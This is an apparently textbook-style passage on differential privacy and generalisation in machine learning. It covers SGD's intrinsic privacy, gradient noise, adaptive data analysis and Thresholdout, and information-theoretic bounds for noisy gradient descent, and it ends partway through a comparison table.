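The randomness in SGD might still hide most people's data in typical datasets. Hyland and Tople (2019), in *An Empirical Study on the Intrinsic Privacy of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, tested this for an observer who sees only the final weights and does not know the random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the data. They tested logistic regression and a neural network with one hidden layer and 500 to 800 parameters on four datasets. For each combination they trained between 9,800 and 25,700 models, varying the seed, one record, or both.

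Changing the seed almost always moved the weights further than changing a record. To express this as a privacy parameter, Hyland and Tople treated the seed's effect as Gaussian noise with standard deviation s in every weight. The standard formula for the Gaussian mechanism then gives an "intrinsic" ε proportional to Δ/s, where Δ is the sensitivity of the final weights. For logistic regression, they used both a proven upper bound on Δ and the largest change they had measured. They set δ to 1/n², where n is the number of training records.

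| Dataset | Logistic regression, proven Δ | Logistic regression, measured Δ | Neural network, measured Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photos of planes and birds | 23.1 | 4.2 | 66 |
| Handwritten 3s and 5s | 18.2 | 4.2 | 66 |
| Adult (census records) | 9.8 | 2.1 | 87 |
| Forest cover | 4.0 | 1.3 | 43 |

The neural networks varied more from seed to seed than the logistic regressions, but their sensitivity was larger still. Both quantities grew with longer training, and sensitivity grew faster.

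Hyland and Tople state that these values are not a privacy guarantee. The formula holds only for ε below 1, and every value in the table is higher, so the figures only compare sensitivity with variability. The measured Δ covers only the records they tried, whereas differential privacy has to cover every possible record, including a patient with a unique diagnosis. Using a single s for all the weights can also hide one weight that barely varies. Most individual weights looked normally distributed when tested, but this does not show that all the weights together behave like independent Gaussian noise.

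They also stopped training before the models overfitted, and did not expect reasonable privacy after that point. They write that, in general, the variability may fall to zero once a model has overfitted or reached a unique minimum.

Even if the assumptions held, the practical benefit would be small. Hyland and Tople used the variability across random seeds to reduce the noise that output perturbation adds to a logistic regression. At a target of ε = 1, this raised accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points with the proven Δ and 0.7 points with the measured Δ.

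### Noise that helped deep networks start training

Researchers have also found benefits from adding noise to gradients on purpose. In 2015, when deep networks were harder to train than they are now, Neelakantan, Vilnis and colleagues published *Adding Gradient Noise Improves Learning for Very Deep Networks*. They added Gaussian noise whose variance fell in proportion to 1/(1 + t)^0.55, where t is the step number. They trained a network with 20 hidden layers to recognise handwritten digits, using three ways of setting the starting weights. The table shows the average test accuracy over 40 runs.

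| Starting weights | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| All zero | 10.1% | 49.7% |
| Simple random values | 51.6% | 53.6% |
| Random values scaled to suit the network | 91.7% | 91.7% |

When all the weights are zero, the hidden units output zero and almost every gradient is zero, so training cannot start without noise. The noise made no difference with well-chosen starting weights, but it helped some more complicated models for which nobody knew good starting weights. One network that learned to answer questions about tables reached perfect test accuracy in 9 of 216 runs with noise and in 1 of 216 without.

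Privacy noise could also help a network start learning from zero initialisation, but its variance does not normally shrink during training. Neelakantan and colleagues found that decaying noise worked better than constant noise. Under their schedule, the variance after 10,000 steps is 0.6% of its initial value. If privacy noise shrank that much at the same clipping norm, a full-batch step would leak about 160 times as much as at the start. Their method also does not bound each example's gradient, so it has no finite ε.

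### Replacing minibatch noise with privacy noise

Minibatch noise seems to help, since small batches often produce models that do better on new data. If the Gaussian noise added for privacy had the same effect, developers of private models could use large batches and let it replace the lost minibatch noise.

Larger batches also help in private training. In *Subsampling is not Magic*, Räisä, Jälkö and Honkela (2024) split the variance of DP-SGD's gradients into a minibatch part and a privacy part. They proved that, at a fixed privacy guarantee, the privacy part stops depending on the batch size as the number of steps goes to infinity. Larger batches therefore reduce the total variance by reducing the minibatch part. The formula for the Rényi divergence of one DP-SGD step shows why the privacy part stays the same. In the table, the sampling rate and the noise multiplier rise together, so the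 average gradient always contains the same amount of privacy noise.

| Sampling rate | Noise multiplier | Rényi divergence per step (order 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.4 | 0.00052 |
| 1% | 4 | 0.0000064 |
| 10% | 40 | 0.0000063 |

Going from 1% to 10% hardly changes the privacy loss, but going down to 0.1% makes it about 80 times larger.

Dörmann, Frisk and colleagues (2021), in *Not all noise is accounted equally*, found evidence that added Gaussian noise can replace the sampling noise in SGD. In a small experiment, full-batch gradient descent did worse on new data than SGD, but adding Gaussian noise removed the difference. They then trained private image classifiers with sampling rates of 14% to 20%, compared with at most 4% in the earlier work they cite. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they matched an earlier accuracy of 66.2% at ε = 4.21 instead of 7.53.

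A larger experiment suggests the opposite. Sander and colleagues trained an image classifier with 25 million parameters on 1.2 million photographs. They fixed the number of steps and the Gaussian noise in the average gradient, and varied only the batch size. Small batches gave better accuracy than large ones, even though training with them used fewer images in total. The added Gaussian noise vector had a typical length of 3, longer than the minibatch gradients themselves, but it did not make up for the minibatch noise lost with larger batches.

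An earlier study had found the same pattern with DP-SGD, which clips gradients. Sander and colleagues found it without clipping, so clipping cannot be the whole explanation. But without clipping, the gradients grew during training, so they were larger relative to the noise than they would be in DP-SGD. Sander and colleagues suggest that private training could borrow large-batch techniques from ordinary training.

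### How noise changes which solution SGD finds

A large model can often fit its training data in many ways. A training method's implicit bias is its tendency to reach one of these solutions rather than another without an explicit penalty. Sander and colleagues studied this bias in a diagonal linear network, which is a linear regression model where each coefficient equals u² − v² and training adjusts u and v.

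If u and v start at a small value α, gradient descent tends to find a solution with few large coefficients. If α is large, it finds one with many moderate coefficients. Scott Pesme, Loucas Pillaud-Vivien and Nicolas Flammarion showed in 2021 that minibatch noise has an effect similar to starting with a smaller α. Sander and colleagues found that extra Gaussian noise reduces this effective α further, multiplying it in total by

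exp(−2γ(h + σ²)A),

where γ is the learning rate, h is the mean square of the measurement, σ is the relative strength of the added noise and A is the training loss accumulated over the run. If h = 1 and 2γA = 1, minibatch noise alone multiplies α by 0.37, and added noise with σ = 0.5 lowers the factor to 0.29.

The added noise also does harm by moving the coefficients in directions that training on the records cannot correct, and the resulting error grows with σ. In a simulation with 40 records and 100 coefficients, only five of them nonzero, the benefit of the noise outweighed this harm, and noisy SGD ended closer to the true coefficients than SGD did.

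The noise in Sander and colleagues' analysis shrinks with the training loss and vanishes when the model fits the data, so its scale behaves like that of minibatch noise. They assumed this because constant noise would keep the model from converging, but they acknowledge that vanishing noise cannot give a finite privacy guarantee. Their theorem therefore does not show that the constant noise of DP-SGD has the same benefit.

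### A network that learns better with constant noise

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Generalization in DP-GD*, prove that constant noise can help in one setting. Each input has one part containing a fixed signal, whose sign gives the class, and another containing random background unrelated to the class. In a photograph, the signal might be a car's wheel and the background the street behind it. A two-layer convolutional network, which applies the same filters to both parts, learns to predict the class by full-batch gradient descent.

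The result depends on how the filters respond. A filter's output has slope 0 when its input z is negative, (z/κ)^(q−1) when z is between 0 and a small threshold κ, and 1 when z is above κ, where q is at least 3. A weak response therefore produces very small gradients. For example, when q = 3 and z is a tenth of κ, the slope is 0.01.

Plain gradient descent starts with small weights, so all responses are weak at first. If the background is much stronger than the signal, the responses to the training examples' backgrounds reach κ first. The network then memorises the backgrounds, its training loss approaches zero, and the gradients become too small for it to learn the signal. Shi and colleagues prove that the network's test loss stays above 0.1 throughout, so stopping early does not help.

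Gaussian noise moves the weights randomly until some filters' responses to the signal exceed κ, where the activation has slope 1. The signal can then grow quickly because all n examples share it, while each background occurs only once. If training stops at the right time, the test error is at most 1%.

Leaving out constants and logarithms, this requires the background to be between n^(1/q) and √n times as strong as the signal. For 1,000 examples and q = 3, the range is 10 to 32. Shi and colleagues also ran simulations with 1,000 examples:

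| Background strength relative to signal | Test accuracy, plain | Test accuracy, with noise |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 13 | 95% | 100% |
| 22 | 75% | 95% |

These conditions are far from ordinary training. The data contain a single signal that is identical in every example apart from its sign. The half of the theorem about private training requires the number of input dimensions to exceed m⁴n², where m is the number of filters and n is the number of examples. The simulation used 100 filters and 1,000 examples, which would require more than 10¹⁴ dimensions, but it had only 2,000. Shi and colleagues say that they do not intend their signal-to-noise conditions as a guide for practice.

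The privacy guarantee may also be weak. Shi and colleagues report no ε for the simulation, but their general formula gives an ε of about 42 for 100 steps at the strongest background and δ = 10⁻⁵. They do not clip gradients, so this bound depends on the inputs having typical lengths for the assumed distribution.

Ding, Lei and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion for a similar network in *Understanding Private Learning From Feature Perspective*. They found that private training needs a stronger signal than plain training, and that if plain training memorises the background, private training does too unless ε is extremely small. In their simulation with a signal 0.6 times as strong as the background, private training at ε = 1 and ε = 5 learned the signal about as well as plain training. At ε = 0.2, the network memorised the background about as much as it learned the signal.

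The two analyses make different assumptions about how far the noise moves the weights. Ding and colleagues limit the accumulated noise to about the size of the random starting weights, so it can hardly activate filters that those weights left inactive. Shi and colleagues assume starting weights too small to reach κ and noise large enough to reach it. Their proof that plain gradient descent fails also requires small starting weights, so larger ones might give the same benefit without privacy noise, much as better starting weights made added noise unnecessary in the 20-layer network of 2015.

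## Why a private method generalises

If no single record has much influence on a model, the model's loss on a training record must be close, on average, to its loss on a new one. The proof uses only the definition of differential privacy, so the result holds for any differentially private training method, any number of parameters and any loss function with values between 0 and 1. By contrast, whether noise helps a neural network learn depends on the network, the data and the amount of noise.

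### Swapping one record

Let the training set S consist of n records z₁, …, z_n, drawn independently from the same source, and let the training procedure M be (ε, δ)-differentially private under replacement. Draw one more record z′ from that source, and let S′ be S with zᵢ replaced by z′.

S and S′ are neighbours, so privacy limits how much the probability of any event can differ between M(S) and M(S′). One such event is that the model's loss on zᵢ exceeds some level t. The expected loss is the integral of that probability over t from 0 to 1, so it obeys the same kind of limit:

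E[ℓ(M(S); zᵢ)] ≤ e^ε · E[ℓ(M(S′); zᵢ)] + δ.

The left side is the expected loss on a training record. On the right, zᵢ is no longer in the training set, so for the model M(S′) it is simply a new record from the same source. The expectation on the right is therefore the expected population risk. Averaging over all n records gives

expected empirical risk ≤ e^ε · expected population risk + δ.

Exchanging S and S′ in the first inequality gives the same result with the two risks exchanged. Neither risk can exceed 1, so the expected generalisation gap, in either direction, is at most

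e^ε − 1 + δ.

Jung, Ligett and colleagues credit the observation to Frank McSherry in *A New Analysis of Differential Privacy's Generalization Guarantees* (2019). Bassily, Nissim and colleagues give this proof in *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2015).

At ε = 0.1 and a negligible δ, the bound is 0.105. The version with the factor e^ε is stronger when the training loss is low. If a classifier trained at ε = 0.1 makes errors on 10% of its training data on average, its expected error on new data is at most 11.1%.

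The limits on false alarms and missed detections give a somewhat tighter bound. They imply that the probability of any event differs between neighbouring datasets by at most (e^ε − 1 + 2δ)/(e^ε + 1), and the expected gap is also at most this large.

| ε | e^ε − 1 | Bound from error rates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.105 | 0.050 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 6.4 | 0.76 |
| 8 | 2,980 | 0.9993 |

Two numbers in [0, 1] differ by at most 1, so the simple bound is vacuous for every ε above 0.69. The better bound is slightly below 1 at ε = 8, but it still allows a model that is almost always right on its training data and almost always wrong on new data. The version with the factor e^ε doesn't help much either, since at ε = 8 it is vacuous unless the expected training loss is below 0.00034. Many private neural networks have an ε in this range. They may generalise well, but this theorem does not explain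 why. Bounds based on how much information a model contains about its training data can be tighter for noisy gradient descent.

### How an analyst overfits a holdout set

Developers usually measure the generalisation gap by testing the model on a holdout set kept out of training. This works well for questions chosen before anyone looks at the holdout data. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of n independent values in [0, 1] differs from the true mean by more than τ with probability at most 2e^(−2τ²n). With 10,000 records, an analyst could ask a trillion questions fixed in advance, and the probability that any answer is off by more than 0.05 would be at most about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰.

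In adaptive data analysis, each question may depend on earlier answers from the same data, so this guarantee no longer applies. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015), which began the formal study of the problem, gives Kaggle's machine learning competitions as an example. Competitors submit a model, see its score on a fixed test set and submit an improved version. At the end, Kaggle scores the best entries on new data, which often reveals substantial overfitting to the reused test set.

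An analyst can overfit a holdout set even with models that have learned nothing. Suppose an analyst submits 1,000 classifiers that guess at random, and learns the exact accuracy of each on a holdout set of 10,000 records. The scores are all near 50%, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point. The analyst reverses the predictions of every classifier that scored below 50%, and combines all 1,000 by majority vote. The combined classifier scores about 60% on the holdout set and 50% on new data. After the reversals, every classifier scores at least 50% on these particular records, and the vote combines their small chance advantages into a larger one.

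Now suppose each score the analyst receives includes normal noise with a standard deviation of two percentage points. The noise is usually larger than the half-point of luck, so the analyst often reverses the wrong classifiers. The combined classifier scores only about 52.4% on the holdout set. Each score is less accurate than before, but the worst error is much smaller.

### Why privacy covers the next question

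The swap proof applies to the combined classifier because of post-processing. The analyst built the classifier from noisy scores without seeing the holdout records, so it is a private output however the analyst chose it. Any later question is also a private output for the same reason. *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2017) gives post-processing and composition as the two properties that make differential privacy a useful design tool here.

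In the example, one record changes a score by at most 0.0001, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.02. A thousand scores have a total ρ of 0.0125, which converts to ε ≈ 0.84 at δ = 10⁻⁶. The simple bound gives no useful limit at that ε. But Bassily and colleagues show that guarantees about the average need only a limit on the difference between probabilities. A ρ of 0.0125 limits that difference to √(ρ/2) = 0.079, so the expected overfitting is at most 7.9 percentage points for any analyst, compared with 2.4 for the analyst in the example.

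Statisticians had connected stability with generalisation long before differential privacy. Their definitions typically require a model's loss to change little when one training record changes. This is enough to show that a single model generalises, but Dwork and colleagues note that such stability can disappear under post-processing or after several adaptive steps. A small change in a model's parameters may barely affect its loss and still reveal a record to an analyst who examines the parameters. Differential privacy avoids this problem because it limits how much one record can change the probability of any output.

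### From an average to a guarantee for every answer

The gap can be small in expectation but occasionally large, and an analyst who asks thousands of questions needs all the answers to be reliable. A transfer theorem guarantees that if a method of answering questions is differentially private over the whole exchange, and its answers are close to the averages in the dataset, then with high probability they are also close to the true values in the population.

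Dwork and colleagues proved the first version. For pure differential privacy, their result requires ε to be at most half the permitted gap τ and the number of records n to be at least 12 ln(4/β)/τ², where β is the permitted probability of failure. For a gap of 0.1 and a failure probability of 5%, ε can be at most 0.05 and n must be at least about 5,300.

Their version for δ > 0 needs an extremely small δ. For the same gap and failure probability, ε can be 0.025 but δ has to be about 10⁻⁸⁸. Nissim and Stemmer (2015), in *On the Generalization Properties of Differential Privacy*, replaced this condition with a much milder one. They proved that for a yes-or-no question chosen by an (ε, δ)-private algorithm, the gap exceeds 13ε with probability at most

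(2δ/ε) · ln(2/ε),

if n is at least (2/ε²) · ln(8/δ). At ε = 0.01 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰, this probability is about 10⁻⁷, whereas the earlier theorem gives a "probability" above 1. The price is a dataset of at least 500,000 records. One might hope that the failure probability could be as small as δ itself, but they show that the factor 1/ε is necessary.

Bassily and colleagues improved the theorem further and extended it to other questions whose answers change by at most 1/n when one record changes. To prove it, they imagine running the whole analysis on about 1/β independent datasets. A monitor that knows the true answers then picks the question with the largest error. Changing one record affects only one run, so the monitor's choice is as private as a single run. If each run had a probability β of producing a bad answer, the monitor would often find one, and the question it picked would have a large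 expected gap. An extension of the swap proof rules out such a gap when the method is private.

Jung and colleagues found a simpler proof. They supposed that, after the last answer, someone replaces the dataset with one drawn from its posterior distribution, which gives the probability of each possible dataset given the questions and answers.

1. The new dataset and the answers have the same joint distribution as the original dataset and the answers. Answers that were accurate for the original data are therefore just as likely to be accurate for the new data. Because the answers were already fixed, they must be close to the average over the posterior distribution.
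2. Under pure ε-privacy, the exchange can raise the probability that a given record has a particular value by a factor of at most e^ε. The posterior average of any question with values in [0, 1] is therefore within e^ε − 1 of the truth.

Adding the two errors gives the theorem. If all answers are within α of the dataset's averages with probability at least 1 − β, and the exchange is (ε, δ)-private, then for any positive c and d the probability that some answer is off by more than

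α + (e^ε − 1) + c + 2d

is at most β/c + δ/d.

### How many questions a dataset can support

The table shows how many records are enough for k questions with error at most α, leaving out constants and most logarithms.

| Questions | Answers | Records |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance | Exact averages | log(k)/α² |
| Adaptive | Exact averages | k/α² |
| Adaptive | Averages with noise | √k/α² |

Doubling the dataset doubles the number of adaptive questions it can support if the answers are exact averages, and quadruples it if the answers are noisy. An analyst can also avoid noise by using a fresh part of the data for each question, but this again requires a number of records proportional to the number of questions, k.

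Which method is better in practice depends on the constants. Jung and colleagues give a formula for Gaussian noise that yields concrete numbers. The following comparison with splitting uses Hoeffding's inequality for each part and requires the errors on all questions to be at most 0.1 with 95% probability.

| Records | Questions with splitting | Questions with noise |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 220 | 150 |
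| 1,000,000 | 1,800 | 11,500 |

The two methods break even at roughly 150,000 records. Earlier proofs had larger constants, so the break-even point was at far larger datasets. Jung and colleagues consider this a major reason why the theory had barely affected practice.

These guarantees hold for every possible analyst, and most analysts overfit less than the worst case. For example, an analyst who takes the majority vote of random classifiers would need about 100,000 exact scores to overfit a million records by 0.1.

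More elaborate private algorithms can answer a number of questions nearly exponential in n. One, private multiplicative weights, keeps an estimate of the whole population and uses the real data only when that estimate gives a poor answer. Its running time grows with the number of possible records, which is about 10¹⁵ if each record has 50 yes-or-no attributes.

Bassily and colleagues report a limit, proved by Moritz Hardt, Jonathan Ullman and Thomas Steinke, on methods that must answer many more than n² adaptive questions. Such a method cannot guarantee errors below even 1/3 if its running time is polynomial in n and less than exponential in the number of attributes. The proof relies on a standard kind of cryptographic assumption, that some functions are easy to compute but take exponential time to invert. The limit applies with or without differential privacy. Simple Gaussian noise already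 answers about n² questions at a fixed accuracy, so no efficient method can do much better against a worst-case analyst.

### The reusable holdout

Most questions to a holdout set only confirm what the training set already suggested. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, use this to make a holdout set last longer. The analyst has full access to the training set but can reach the holdout set only through an algorithm called Thresholdout. For each question, Thresholdout compares the average on the training set with the average on the holdout set:

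- If the difference is below a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the training average. The analyst learns only that the two roughly agree.
- If the difference is above the threshold, it returns the holdout average plus noise and deducts one from a budget. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

Only questions that overfit the training set use up the budget. The total number of questions can therefore be exponential in the size of the holdout set, as long as the number that overfit grows more slowly than the square of that size.

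Dwork and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data with 10,000 training records, 10,000 holdout records and 10,000 variables. The labels were random, so no classifier could be right more than 50% of the time on new data. The simulated analyst kept the variables whose correlation with the label had the same sign in the training and holdout sets and was at least one standard deviation from zero in each. The analyst then combined up to 500 of them into a classifier and tested it on the same holdout set.

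With an ordinary holdout set, the classifier with 500 variables had an average reported accuracy of over 63% on both sets over 100 repetitions. A useless variable passes the analyst's test with probability 5%, so about 500 of the 10,000 pass. In the holdout set, their correlation with the label averages about 0.015 in the direction the analyst expects. Adding up 500 such variables gives the right label for 63% of the holdout records. Dwork and colleagues point out that cross-validation would not have helped, because it would still use the same data to choose the variables and test the classifier.

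With Thresholdout, the analyst's classifier showed essentially no overfitting to the holdout set, and the reported accuracy was correct to within about 0.04, the threshold. In a second experiment, 20 of the variables were weakly predictive, and a classifier that used only those 20 would be right about 61% of the time. The analyst still found a good classifier using Thresholdout, so the protection did not hide real patterns.

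The experiment used less noise and a lower threshold than the theorem requires. When the budget is small, the theorem's constants require about 1.7 million holdout records per unit of budget to keep errors to at most 0.1 on 1,000 questions with 95% probability, and the experiment had 10,000 in total. The experiment therefore shows that the method can work against one common way of overfitting, but not that a holdout set of this size is safe against every analyst.

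### Generalisation without privacy

A method can generalise without being private. Suppose a model predicts every value in [0, 1] as the exact average of its n training values, and its loss is the squared error. The exact average contains no noise, so it cannot be differentially private. If the values have variance v, the expected loss is v(1 − 1/n) on the training data and v(1 + 1/n) on new data. The gap is 2v/n, which is at most 0.0005 for 1,000 records. The swap proof gives an equally small bound only if ε is about 0.0005.

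Exact averages also show why generalisation is harder to preserve over several steps than privacy. Each of the 1,000 exact scores in the earlier example was within a percentage point or two of a classifier's true accuracy, but using them together caused overfitting. Privacy losses add up predictably, whereas accurate answers to separate questions do not guarantee an accurate answer to a question that the analyst builds from all of them.

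Even for adaptive analysis, differential privacy is stricter than necessary. It must hold for every pair of neighbouring datasets, including ones the source would almost never produce. In 2019, Katrina Ligett and Moshe Shenfeld defined a weaker condition, local statistical stability, which limits how much the answers change the posterior distribution of the data. *Adaptive Data Analysis with Correlated Observations* (2022) describes this condition as both necessary and sufficient for adaptive generalisation, but says it had not yet led to new algorithms. Differential privacy is easier to use because designers can choose the noise from a question's sensitivity, without knowing anything about the source of the data.

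Jung and colleagues suggest that the posterior distribution may also explain why real analysts overfit less than the worst-case bounds allow. These analysts may ask questions whose posterior averages stay close to the true answers.

### A small gap and a low error

Privacy limits the generalisation gap but not the training error. A classifier that guesses each label by tossing a coin has ε = 0 and no expected gap, but it is wrong half the time.

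For this reason, Nissim and Stemmer treat privacy, low training error and generalisation as three separate properties of a private learning algorithm. Their theorem derives generalisation from privacy and low training error, so a designer still has to prove that the algorithm fits its training data well. Noise usually makes that harder, and for some tasks privacy greatly increases the number of records needed. For example, Chaudhuri and colleagues measured a 24% test error for output perturbation on the Adult dataset. At their ε of 0.1, the expected gap between training and test error for a single training run is at most 0.05, so most of that error must have been present on the training data too.

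## Generalisation bounds for noisy gradient descent

Generalisation bounds derived directly from the noise in training can be tighter than those based on ε, and they also apply to noisy training runs that were not designed to be private.

### Information between the data and the model

Let S be the training set and θ the trained model. Their mutual information measures how much the model reveals about the data on average:

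I(S; θ) = E[ ln( P(S, θ) / (P(S) · P(θ)) ) ].

The ratio divides the likelihood of this dataset and this model occurring together by what it would be if the model came from an unrelated dataset. With the natural logarithm, I is measured in nats, each about 1.44 bits. I is 0 if the model does not depend on the data, and at most ln k if the method picks one of k fixed models.

The bound also needs a limit on how much the loss varies. A loss is s-sub-Gaussian if ln E[e^(λ(ℓ − Eℓ))] ≤ λ²s²/2 for every λ, which means that its tails are no heavier than those of a normal variable with standard deviation s. Losses in [0, 1] satisfy this with s = 1/2. Building on work by Daniel Russo and James Zou, Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, proved that for independent records the expected gap, in either direction, is at most

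√(2s² · I(S; θ)/n),

or √(I/(2n)) for losses in [0, 1]. If an analyst picks the best of 1,000 fixed classifiers using 10,000 records, I is at most 6.9 nats and the expected gap at most 1.9 percentage points. A million parameters stored in 32 bits each could hold 22 million nats, for which the bound is a useless 33.

The proof rests on an inequality due to Monroe Donsker and Srinivasa Varadhan. For any distributions P and Q and any function f,

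D(P‖Q) ≥ E_P[f] − ln E_Q[e^f],

where D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the limit of the Rényi divergence as α approaches 1.

1. Let P be the distribution of real pairs (S, θ), and let Q pair each model with a fresh dataset. Then D(P‖Q) is I(S; θ).
2. Let f be λ times the difference between population risk and empirical risk. Its average under P is λg, where g is the expected gap.
3. Under Q the dataset had no influence on the model, so the empirical risk is an average of n independent losses. This gives ln E_Q[e^f] ≤ λ²s²/(2n).
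4. So I ≥ λg − λ²s²/(2n) for every λ. The best choice, λ = ng/s², gives I ≥ ng²/(2s²), which rearranges to the theorem.

### How much one noisy step reveals

*Generalization Error Bounds for Noisy, Iterative Algorithms* (Pensia, Jog and Loh, 2018) applied this theorem to training. Suppose each step uses a gradient of norm at most L, plus normal noise with standard deviation σ in each of d coordinates. The final model contains no more information about the training data than the whole sequence of models does, and the chain rule for mutual information splits the sequence's information into one term per step.

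At a single step, the noisy gradient has an expected squared length of at most L² + dσ². A normal variable has the greatest entropy of all variables with a given mean squared length. Subtracting the entropy of the noise from that maximum leaves at most

(d/2) · ln(1 + L²/(dσ²)) ≤ L²/(2σ²)

nats of information about the batch. The learning rate cancels because it scales the gradient and the noise equally. For T steps and losses in [0, 1], the expected gap is therefore at most

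(L/(2σ)) · √(T/n).

With 10,000 records, batches of 100, L = 1 and σ = 0.2, each step reveals at most 12.5 nats. One pass of 100 steps therefore reveals at most 1,250 nats, and the generalisation gap is at most 0.25. After 16 passes, the bound on the gap reaches 1 and is uninformative.

The proof does not require convexity or smoothness, and it allows clipped gradients, unlike the known proofs of convergent last-iterate privacy. It does require that the choice of batches not depend on the parameters. For ordinary SGD, which adds no noise, the information can be infinite. Pensia and colleagues point out that this would not prove overfitting, because the bound may be loose.

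Much of the looseness of the bound in the worked run comes from treating the entire gradient as information about the batch. In the first pass, all the records in a batch are new, and the average of 100 independent gradients typically differs from its expected value by at most 0.1. Only that deviation depends on which records the batch contains, and counting it alone reduces the information per step from 12.5 nats to 0.125 and the bound on the generalisation gap from 0.25 to 0.025. *Generalization Bounds for Noisy Iterative Algorithms Using Properties of Additive Noise Channels* (2021) also uses the fact that a record used only once is independent of all earlier parameters.

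### Stability of Langevin methods

Mou, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization Bounds of SGLD for Non-convex Learning*, studied stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is noisy SGD whose noise is set by a temperature τ. They compared two runs on datasets that differ in one record, using the squared Hellinger distance ½∫(√p − √p′)², where p and p′ are the densities of the two runs' parameters.

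Applying the same update to both runs cannot increase this distance, for the same reason that post-processing cannot weaken privacy. The distance between the parameters themselves has no such property when the loss is non-convex. The Hellinger distance grows only because of the changed record, and the noise limits how fast. For continuous Langevin diffusion with losses in [0, 1], the expected gap after time t is at most

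(L/n) · √(2t/τ).

With full batches, η = 0.1 and the other values from the worked run, the temperature is 0.002. A thousand steps correspond to t = 100, and the bound is 0.032. The step-by-step information bound for the same run is larger, at 0.79, because it falls only as 1/√n.

When each step uses one random record, Mou and colleagues obtain the 1/n rate only for steps where the noise level σ is at least about 1.7 times the largest difference between two records' gradients. For steps below this threshold, they use the fact that a step picks the changed record with probability 1/n, so each such step adds a term of order 1/n to the bound.

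The other result compares the model's distribution with a normal distribution fixed before anyone sees the data. Weight decay pulls the parameters back towards that normal distribution, so the contribution of early steps fades exponentially. The bound falls only as 1/√n, but it uses the gradient lengths that occur in training instead of L.

### Bounds that use observed gradients

In a deep network, the largest possible gradient length, L, may be enormous or infinite, which makes any bound containing L useless. Even the observed gradient lengths are misleading if all the gradients agree, because a record's gradient reveals little about that record if it could have been predicted from the other records.

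In *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGLD via Data-Dependent Estimates*, Negrea, Haghifam and colleagues (2019) therefore predict each step's gradient from part of the training set and count only the prediction error, which they call incoherence. If one-dimensional gradients average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, their average squared length is about 1 but their variance is only 0.01. The version that worked best predicts from all records but one. With small batches, most steps don't use the remaining record, and those steps add nothing to the bound.

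Across several datasets and architectures, the squared incoherence was 100 to 10,000 times smaller than the squared gradient length. The resulting bound stayed below the trivial value for many more epochs than the earlier bound, which used gradient lengths. It was tightest at small learning rates and high temperatures, where Negrea and colleagues say very low training error would be hard to reach.

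Researchers have extended the approach to SGD without added noise. They analyse a noisy copy of the run that exists only in the proof, then add the difference between its loss and the real model's to the bound. *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent with Predictable Virtual Noise* (2026) and *Leveraging Flatness to Improve Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGD* (2026) refine this idea. The second uses flat regions of the loss, where small changes to the parameters barely change the loss.

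### A bound that does not grow with time

*Temperature is All You Need for Generalization in Langevin Dynamics* (Harel, Wolanowsky and colleagues, 2025) gives a generalisation bound for Langevin diffusion that holds however long training lasts. The parameters start from a normal distribution ν, and the weight decay must match ν so that the parameters would keep that distribution if there were no data. The stationary distribution p_∞ is then proportional to ν · e^(−F/τ), where F is the training loss without the weight decay and τ is the temperature.

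The distribution p_t at time t may never get close to p_∞, but the divergence D(p_t‖p_∞) cannot increase. This is a general form of the second law of thermodynamics. Writing out the logarithms gives

D(p_t‖ν) = D(p_t‖p_∞) − D(ν‖p_∞) + (F₀ − F_t)/τ ≤ (F₀ − F_t)/τ,

where F₀ and F_t are the average training losses at the start and at time t. The information that the model holds about its data is therefore at most the fall in training loss divided by the temperature. If the loss falls from 0.69 to zero at τ = 0.002, that is 345 nats, and with 10,000 records the expected gap is at most 0.13.

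This argument does not require convexity or bounded gradients, and the resulting bound does not depend on the number of parameters. Two earlier bounds that also stop growing contain a factor of at least e^(4C/τ), where C bounds the loss. At C = 0.69 and τ = 0.002, that factor is at least e^1380. However, the new proof applies to continuous time, and the stationary distribution of an algorithm with large steps is usually unknown.

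### From a privacy guarantee to a limit on information

Suppose training satisfies ρ-zCDP and the records are independent. By the chain rule, the information about S is a sum over records, where each term is the information about record i given the records before it. Because the records are independent, conditioning on all the others as well can only increase that term. It is then at most the average divergence between models trained on S and on S with record i redrawn. Privacy limits this divergence to ρ for every pair of neighbours, so

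I(S; θ) ≤ ρn,

and for losses in [0, 1] the expected gap is at most √(ρ/2), the same limit as for the noisy holdout scores. Bun and Steinke proved information bounds of this kind. Without independence, group privacy gives only ρn².

The table converts ρ to ε at δ = 10⁻⁶ and compares this bound with the earlier one from false alarms and missed detections.

| ε | ρ | Bound from error rates | Bound from information |
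|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00018 | 0.050 | 0.0095 |
| 0.5 | 0.0044 | 0.24 | 0.047 |
| 2 | 0.068 | 0.76 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 0.91 | 0.9993 | 0.67 |

The information bound is smaller because it depends on the average privacy loss, whereas ε at δ = 10⁻⁶ describes a rare, large one.

In the one-pass run with batches of 100, replacing a record changes one average gradient by at most 0.02, so ρ = 0.005 and the generalisation gap is at most 0.05. For the full-batch run of 1,000 steps, ρ = 0.0005 and the bound is 0.016, half the stability bound for the diffusion.

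*From Privacy to Generalization* (2026) bounds the max-information of DP-SGD. Max-information replaces the average log-ratio with its largest value outside a set of small probability. Bounding it limits both the probability of a large generalisation gap and the average gap. The theorem applies to runs in which every batch contains independent records. *On the Generalization Error of Differentially Private Algorithms via Typicality* (2026) tightens mutual-information bounds using the fact that a private method produces similar outputs on similar datasets.

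### Average cases and worst cases

Privacy and these generalisation bounds both limit how much a model's distribution changes when one record changes, but they differ in which changes count.

| | Datasets | What the method limits |
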